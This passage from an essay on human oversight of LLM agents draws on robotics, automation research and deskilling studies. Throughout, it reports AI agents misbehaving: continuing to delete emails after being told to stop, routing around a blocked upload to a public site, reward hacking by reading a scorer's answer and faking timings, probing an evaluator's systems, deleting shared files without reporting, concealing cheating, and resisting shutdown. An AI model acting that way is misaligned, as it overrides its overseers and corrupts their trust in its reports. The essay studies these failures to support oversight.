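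Asking more questions has diminishing returns. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent writing database queries was told to ask ten questions before answering. On average, 4.8 of them addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were not critical, and the user could not answer 1.8. Unanswerable questions are especially dangerous when the agent knows more than its overseer. If the agent asks the finance manager which database index to use, the manager may guess so that work can continue, and the agent will then treat the guess as an instruction.

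### Whether the agent accepts direction

Robot designers could usually assume that a machine would try to follow its operator's commands. IHMC's Atlas fell over and missed its grip, but it was not pursuing a different goal. That assumption is less safe with language models, because some have resisted being stopped in tests.

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no software enforced it. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox would have stopped the deletions whether or not the agent obeyed her.

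A refusal can also have less effect than the overseer expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents typically look for another way to proceed after they are denied permission. This is often useful, but the alternative can be worse. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that attempt. Telling an agent that the report must stay inside the company is more effective than refusing a single upload, because it covers both routes.

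### When the agent directs the overseer

In coactive design, directability should run in both directions, so the machine should also be able to influence the person. This helped at the DARPA contest, where the operator could look at the ground and decide whether a warning about a risky footstep made sense. An agent that knows more than its overseer should have even more to contribute, and ignoring its advice would waste much of its value.

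A human overseer reads the agent's explanations all the time, and may be unable to tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good. The agent may then end up directing the person whose job is to direct it. Anthropic dealt with a version of this problem by removing the agent's explanations from its classifier's input, so that the agent can't use them to get something approved. The classifier did worse on the test of overstepping when its input included those explanations and the results from the agent's tools.

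Language models can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Some ways of training and prompting the models made them considerably more persuasive but less accurate. An overseer who takes persuasiveness as a sign of accuracy could therefore be badly wrong.

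Flattery creates a different problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model that gave them more. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved people supervising an agent's work, so they show that these influences exist but not how strongly they affect oversight.

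Suppose the finance manager tells the agent to skip the balance comparison to save time. A useful agent would object and explain what could go wrong. If the agent instead agreed to please the manager and carried on, the manager would take this as confirmation from something that knows more about databases than they do. The more readily an agent accepts direction, the more important it is that it also warns the overseer about bad instructions.

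Deliberate deception is even harder to resist. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed when someone was using a compromised agent to deceive them.

An agent's advice, like a critic's objections, is safest when it points to something the overseer can check, such as a customer whose balance has changed. The overseer will be unable to check some good advice, and if it concerns an irreversible step, a second opinion from someone who can check it would be wise.

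## How many agents one person can oversee, and what happens to their skill

An overseer who can get a second opinion still has limited attention and must divide it when running several agents. Roboticists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to operate several robots at once. They asked how long a robot could work unattended and how much time a person needed to get it going again. Oversight also depends on the person's ability to judge the work, which may weaken after years of leaving that work to a machine.

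### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect tolerance (NT) as the time a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is the time a person then spends getting it back to work. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run effectively at once.

A robot that needs IT minutes of attention in every cycle of NT + IT minutes takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. Dividing the person's whole time by that fraction gives

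fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a finance manager runs several agents, each reconciling one group of customer accounts. Each agent works for 20 minutes before it needs an answer, and each answer takes the manager 2 minutes. The fan-out, or the number of agents the manager can run at once, is 20/2 + 1 = 11.

Overseeing 11 agents would leave the manager no time for anything else. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that limit, the manager could oversee only 7 agents.

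The formula also assumes that every agent gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits 3 minutes for the manager, the fan-out falls to 20/5 + 1, or 5 agents. Even this is an upper limit, not a forecast of how many agents the manager could handle well.

An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves to their targets but needed new plans when something unexpected happened. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, and queues for the operator's attention caused an average of 35 seconds. Including waiting time lowered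 the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four versions of the software the operator used.

The smallest cut came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak, but an overseer of AI agents could similarly lose track of them while tidying a dashboard.

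Interaction time is also harder to measure than the formula suggests. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected the total to grow with the number of robots, so an interaction time measured with one agent would be too short for a person running eleven. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of interaction time, so a quicker way to click "approve" would save the manager very little.

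Olsen and Wood at first measured neglect time without a user, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than people left robots alone in practice. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often set it shorter goals because they didn't trust it to sort out small problems.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, built a new model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can oversee at once. The further the person's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further fan-out fell below what that ability would have allowed. A manager who expects agents to need help every five minutes when they can work for longer will interrupt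 them needlessly, and one who expects them to last an hour when they can't will leave some of them stuck.

### Productive at the wrong thing

Fan-out measures productivity, so it is a poor guide to oversight. Olsen and Goodrich recognised part of the problem: a robot moving quickly towards its target looks effective even when it is driving into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that guesses which rule applies can spend 20 minutes reconciling accounts by the wrong one. If it stopped after five minutes to ask, its neglect tolerance would be lower and, by the formula, the manager could run only three such agents instead of 11.

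An agent that never needs attention has an infinite fan-out, meaning that one person could oversee any number of them. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the fully autonomous agent in their blocks experiment had "an infinite tolerance for neglect", but people also found this version the hardest to follow.

A more useful calculation for oversight starts from the time needed to check the work. If an agent delivers a result every *T* minutes and a person needs *C* minutes to check it properly, the person can keep up with *T*/*C* agents. When results arrive every 20 minutes and take 15 minutes to check, the manager can oversee one agent, not 11. Reading every step of the 45-minute run described earlier would take one person 90 minutes, so keeping up with one such agent would take two people.

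More capable agents don't raise the number one person can oversee unless their work also becomes easier to check, and faster agents lower it. A person who checked only a sample of the work could oversee more agents, but how many would depend on how many errors the company is willing to miss.

An agent that works independently can also require a person's attention before the run starts. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more effort than the robot saved. A long specification for a coding agent poses the same risk, although writing it may help the person find out what they want.

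### The irony of automation

All these calculations treat the overseer's ability as fixed, but Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation gradually reduces it. She pointed out that designers who think of the operator as unreliable still leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In a mostly automatic plant, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both depend on abilities the operator has stopped using.

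A skilled operator who spends a long time monitoring may lose their skill. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet an operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

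The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called to a sudden failure has no time for that. People who have been watching a system instead of running it are slower to notice that something is wrong and less able to take over, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An overseer who has only lost track of an agent can catch up by reading for a while, which takes much less time than rebuilding a lost skill.

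Another of Bainbridge's ironies applies to agents that are better at the work than their overseers. A company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A finance manager who compares customer balances and ignores the database commands is judging results in this way.

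Bainbridge reasoned from industrial experience and ran no experiment for the paper, but later experiments have partly supported her. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails. The name refers to tall trees, which fall the farthest. Three of these researchers had helped write the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from which the effect comes.

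Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine did more of a given stage or took over a later one. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. To combine very different experiments, the meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if an outcome rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase.

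| Outcome | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance after a breakdown, when people did the task by hand | −0.34 |

The evidence for a lower workload was the weakest of the five. The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. LLM agents are well past that point, since they choose actions and carry them out.

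Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, disputed that this trade-off applies to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study behind this objection was not a proper test. For now, the trade-off is better established for simple tasks than for complex work such as running a power station or a finance department.

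The experiments in the meta-analysis also studied complete breakdowns, after which people resumed doing the task themselves. An overseer who could never do the task can't take over in this way, and an agent's mistakes rarely look like a breakdown. The loss of awareness is therefore the result most likely to apply to overseeing more capable agents.

### Evidence of lost skill

An experiment lasting an hour or two can show that people lose track of a machine, but it is too short to show that they lose a skill. Some of the best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, though doctors still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared these unassisted examinations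 with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. All the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within about three months. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI or work without it, and the patients in the two periods may have differed, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop.

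People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software developers. All of them used a programming library that was new to them, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. The group with the assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group.

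The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is close to what an overseer does. How developers used the assistant also seemed to matter, although they chose this for themselves. Those who asked it to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered only one short session, so it doesn't show whether the developers would have caught up later.

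Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an LLM. This is weaker evidence, because people may do less of the work while getting help and still be able to do it themselves the next day.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine Bainbridge's argument with this kind of research and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question an answer. Experts get out of practice and beginners don't become experts, so both have to judge the output by how convincing it looks. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next careless approval more likely.

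Each step is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to help with their own work. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, a study would need to follow overseers for months and regularly test them on faults with known answers.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again.

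Their remedies fall into six groups. Some are much more useful than others to an overseer who could not do the agent's work.

| Remedy | Example | For an overseer less competent than the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | They can write down the result they expect, though not how to achieve it |
| Better-designed decisions | Review a batch of related changes together | Useful if the batch shows consequences they understand |
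| Monitoring the overseer | Plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them | Fair only for errors they could be expected to recognise |
| Training | Regularly do the work without AI | They should practise their own part, such as reconciling accounts |
| Workload | Take breaks, rotate tasks and share long shifts | Just as useful |
| Roles | Keep approval away from anyone who gains from it | Just as useful |

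Planting errors is the most informative of these because it measures whether oversight works, but a precise estimate requires many errors. If an overseer catches 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Bainbridge also warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling overseers about the planted errors and pointing out each one afterwards should reduce that problem.

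Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for performance reviews. An overseer whose pay depends on catching planted errors might learn to spot those and little else. Some early research suggests that people may also dislike the friction. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons for their remedies but do not test whether they work together.

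### The fly that stood in for the group

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) show what an overseer's skill consists of in practice. They observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary laboratory work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right answer to pass the automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the researchers' review found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed.

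With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. Someone who didn't know why the laboratory averages each fly first might have read the code and seen nothing odd in the shortcut.

Another error was harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly catch a different kind of mistake by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, but that pattern could look normal even with a one-frame shift.

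Passi and Singh conclude that to oversee an agent effectively, a person must understand the agent and its limits, see enough of what it does, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers had worked mostly on intervention, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts. These are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, but they do little for someone who can't tell when to press pause. The human-robot teaming researchers made similar recommendations but put less weight on what the overseer has to know. The fieldwork can't establish how often such errors occur.

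### When automated checks do better

Losing these skills may not matter much. Few accountants could now keep a large company's books by hand, and nobody thinks that makes the accounts less reliable. If software catches more errors than people do, a company could stop maintaining the old skills and spend the money on better checks. Evidence from Anthropic supports this, since its automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

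Bainbridge accepted part of this argument. She thought people could not watch for rare faults and that automatic alarms would have to do it instead. But somebody then has to monitor the alarms, and an operator who has come to depend on an alarm is unlikely to notice when it stops working.

Automated checks could catch both the shortcut and the off-by-one error in the fly example, but only someone who understood the method would think to write them. The existing check missed the shortcut because it compared only the final numbers. A better one could rerun the analysis with each fly removed in turn. If the agent had relied on one fly, removing any of the others would leave the answer unchanged. The off-by-one error would show up in a test recording where a leg starts to move at a known frame. Once written, both checks could run automatically on every later analysis.

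An organisation that relies on automated checks therefore still needs people who can:

- *Say what counts as correct.* A program can compare balances, but somebody has to know that quarterly customers follow different rules.
- *Test the checks.* Feeding them known faults shows whether they still work after the software or the agent changes.
- *Interpret a warning.* When the agent's figures and the bank statement disagree, somebody has to find out which is wrong.
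- *Recognise an unfamiliar case.* A newly acquired company may bill its customers in a way that no existing check covers.

To do all this, the manager needs a good understanding of billing but doesn't need to be able to write a database migration. People have usually acquired that understanding by doing billing, so Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies here too. A company could address it by having a few people keep doing some of the work by hand, and by having new staff reconcile accounts themselves before they oversee agents that do it. The company probably doesn't need every overseer to keep every skill.

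### Teams of agents

Someone who can't oversee ten agents separately might put them in a team and deal only with the agent that coordinates it. This gets around the limits on fan-out, but the person sees less of each agent and has less control over it. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found this tradeoff when operators command robots in groups, which they have to do to run large numbers of them.

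A team of agents can also leave a long record for its overseer to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Mistakes can also arise between agents, as when one passes on incomplete information and another doesn't ask for the rest.

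Like human groups, a team of agents might also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less because somebody else might act.

Suppose one agent writes the code for a billing migration, another copies the records and a third compares the totals. All three may notice that the same 40 customers are missing, but each may leave the problem for another agent to deal with, so none of them tells the finance manager.

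Making one agent responsible for following up such problems might prevent this, and would give the manager one agent to ask about the missing customers. That agent could still be wrong, so the manager should also be able to look up the customers without relying on it.

Responsibility can also become unclear among the people involved. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. They recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to redo work, and give those people the time and training to do so. A manager nominally in charge of 11 agents who has time to check only one would take the blame for failures by the other ten without being able to oversee them.

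## Whether the agent can be assumed to share the goal

A manager who has time to check only one of 11 agents is trusting the other 10 to work on the right thing. In a team of people, that trust rests on a usually unspoken agreement that Klein and colleagues called the Basic Compact.

### The Basic Compact

People who enter the compact agree to pursue the joint work and do the coordination it requires. Each gives up some short-term aims for the larger one, tries to act predictably, and helps repair misunderstandings. Anyone who intends to drop out has to tell the others.

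Klein and colleagues illustrate this with an example they simplified from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, but Alice does, so he follows her car. Because she has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly than usual and avoids a shorter route that would be hard to follow. But suppose a friend made the arrangement, and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him.

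The overseer of an LLM agent usually depends on how other people set the agent up. A developer trained it, and an employer may have written its standing instructions, but the finance manager who relies on it has only typed a request.

The compact doesn't require partners to want the same things in general. Drivers on a motorway have different destinations but follow the rules because they all want to arrive safely. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may break those rules, but turns on the hazard lights to warn other drivers. By this standard, an AI agent wouldn't need to share all of its overseer's values, but it would need to keep to the task and its limits, and to signal clearly before it stopped doing so.

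Klein and colleagues wanted a machine to both understand and accept the joint goal. Current models understand most instructions well, but it is harder to tell whether they accept them.

### Joint intention

Other researchers had already tried to define such agreements formally. After Johnson and Vera published their argument for teamwork, Cohen, Grosz and colleagues (2019) replied in a letter, *The Case for Teamwork*, that they and many others had been making the same case for three decades. They listed theories of teamwork and programs based on them. Johnson and Vera answered that they had not claimed the idea was new and were writing for engineers who still ignored it.

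*On Acting Together*, a 1990 paper on that list by Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, treats a joint intention as a shared commitment. In simplified form, two parties have one if:

- both want the goal, both believe that they haven't achieved it yet, and each knows this about the other
- each keeps the goal until both know that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone
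- a party who discovers any of these alone takes on a new goal, which is to let the partner know.

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to reconcile the March accounts by Friday. On Wednesday the agent finds that the bank's file lacks two days of payments, so it can't finish, and it stops without telling anyone. The manager could easily have requested the missing data, but takes the silence to mean that the work is on track and sends the board unreconciled figures on Friday. After that, the manager can no longer treat an agent's silence as a sign of progress and has to keep checking.

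A 1996 paper by Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus deals with group plans that no single member knows in full. In their account, each party intends to do its own part and also intends that the others succeed in theirs. This helps explain why people assist each other and keep out of each other's way without instructions.

Programmers built some of these ideas into software. Klein and colleagues describe systems in which a general model of teamwork notified the other agents when one failed, so programmers needed fewer rules for particular failures.

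Designers of such systems, and of robots, could assume the compact held because they wrote both the machine's goals and the requirement that it report.

### What training on scores rewards

Developers don't write an LLM agent's goals in this way. They train the agent partly by reinforcement learning. It attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If a shortcut earns a high score without completing the task as intended, training reinforces it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent this. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes a deployed agent as running a policy, or way of choosing actions, that training selected because it scored well with graders.

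*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

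This problem is probably worst on hard tasks. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *h*, the scorer catches a shortcut with probability *d*, and a caught shortcut earns no reward, the same as an honest failure. The shortcut earns more on average whenever 1 − *d* is greater than *h*. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the scorer has to catch more than 10% of shortcuts for honest attempts to earn more. If they succeed 20% of the time, it has to catch more than 80%. On an impossible task, a shortcut with any chance of going uncaught earns more on average than an honest report of failure, unless the developer rewards the report too.

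This leaves out penalties for cheating and the other training that developers use to make models honest. But it fits the results of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 leading models. Models that almost never took shortcuts on standard tasks took more of them on harder versions. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit lowered the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of almost 90%, and the models still completed as many tasks.

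The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a hacking exercise, which made the task impossible. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A partner with a joint intention would have reported that it couldn't do the task.

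### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models' behaviour. Its cheating test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

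Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Failing to file the report would have breached the compact even if the deletion had been an honest mistake.

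Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but the interval around that score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models could easily change. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be chance.

Later models from the same company also tended to do better. Claude Opus 5 had scored 14.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. In its own tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more. It concluded that training methods have a large influence on how much models cheat. Developers can therefore reduce cheating, but an overseer can't assume that a skilled agent's developer has done so.

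Any such rate also depends on detecting the cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and so plants loopholes in the tasks that software can detect an agent using. This reliably counts the use of those loopholes, though an agent might also find others.

### Cheating and intent

Gray Swan's test records what an agent did, so it can't show whether the agent misread the limits, ignored them or broke them knowingly. The agent that deleted the shared file may have thought nobody needed it and so seen nothing to report.

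AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. When it asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Thaman found explicit reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, and suggests that models often present a shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

Other cases are harder to excuse. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that referred to an instruction not to cheat while disobeying it. Even these cases don't establish what the models intended, because reasoning text may omit part of what drove an action.

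Giving models an explicit rule helps to show whether they cheat because they misunderstand what is allowed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, with and without instructions against cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from uncertainty about what was allowed, or from models treating an unstated rule as no rule. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under these instructions, and misunderstanding is a poor explanation for that.

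The cause of an agent's mistakes matters when an overseer decides what to check. An agent that misunderstands a rule will make mistakes in checked and unchecked work alike, but one that has learned to satisfy its checks will make fewer mistakes where it expects someone to look. The balances that the finance manager always compares might then be correct while other records are wrong.

Agents can also become more likely to cheat after seeing another agent cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. An overseer who rejects one agent's cheat should therefore also remove it from any record that other agents read.

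### The word "teammate"

If agents don't reliably keep the compact, calling them teammates may be a mistake. Researchers argued about this long before LLM agents existed. William Clancey thought true collaborators have projects of their own, not just assigned jobs, and preferred to call machines assistants. Klein and colleagues were sympathetic to this view but kept the language of teamwork because they thought it could help designers build automation that surprises people less often.

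A designer who imagines a good colleague is likely to think of features that few people expect of a spreadsheet, such as warning that it will miss a deadline or asking whether last month's instructions still apply. Observability, predictability and directability came from this kind of comparison, which a designer can use without believing that a machine has loyalties. Klein and colleagues also warned against copying people too closely, as an engineer would by insisting that aeroplanes need flapping wings.

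Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack much of what makes a good teammate, such as a shared understanding of the work and a willingness to put the group's needs first. Someone who accepts a robot as a teammate may trust it to have these qualities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to think of machines as powerful tools under human control. He argues that treating them as teammates encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better, and obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong.

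LLM agents strengthen the critics' case because they write like colleagues. If an accountant reports that the balances match, the manager can reasonably assume that the accountant checked, partly because an accountant who made it up could lose their job. An agent's report can sound the same, but the agent has nothing comparable to lose. Calling the agent a teammate also makes it easier to describe a deleted file as the team's mistake, even though somebody chose the agent, gave it access and left it running.

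But the word "tool" can mislead as well. A person who thinks of an agent as a tool may not consider that it could look for a way around a refusal, or give up without mentioning it.

Choudhuri and colleagues say the question is still contested. Much of the disagreement would disappear if designers kept the requirements that the comparison produced and companies stopped using the word for their products, because the critics are mainly concerned with what users believe, while the defenders care mainly about what designers remember to build. Researchers could test the word's effect on users by giving two groups the same agent under different names and counting the bad results that each group accepts.

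### Auditing the agent as a contractor

An overseer can treat an agent much as a homeowner treats a builder. The homeowner doesn't assume that the builder cares about the house as much as they do, so they agree on the work, inspect it in stages and hold back part of the payment until the end. But an agent has no fee to lose and can't be sued, so limits on its access have to partly replace a contract's penalties.

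Observability becomes more important under this arrangement, and the evidence should come from records that the agent can't edit. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. In five of the incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the collection can only include incidents that somebody noticed, and successful cover-ups would be the hardest to find.

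Predictability changes more, because a manager who trusts a colleague's aims can predict many things they never discussed, such as that the colleague won't delete awkward records to make the totals match. With a contractor, the manager should count only on terms that they have both agreed to and that someone can enforce or check.

Coactive design also requires each party to be predictable to the other, but this is undesirable when the agent may not share the manager's goal. An agent that can predict which accounts the manager will check only needs to get those right. The same applies to observability, since o3 could return the scorer's answer only because it had access to that answer. The manager should choose the accounts at random after the agent has finished, and keep the balances used for comparison where the agent can't read them.

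If the agent doesn't share the goal, the manager can still rely on forms of directability that don't need its cooperation, such as withdrawing access or refusing to accept the result. These matter because, in tests, some models have resisted being stopped. Hints and warnings are less dependable, because they work only if the agent tries to use them well. The optional help that Johnson and colleagues associated with great teams also depends on the agent trying to be useful, and no contract could list everything a good colleague would think to mention.

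Full audits would be a lot of work for supervising an agent that cheats in about 1% of runs, so a manager could reserve them for deletions and payments. Any agreement should still require the agent to say when the work can't be done. The manager can test this by occasionally assigning a reconciliation with part of the bank file missing and checking whether the agent reports the gap or returns matching totals.
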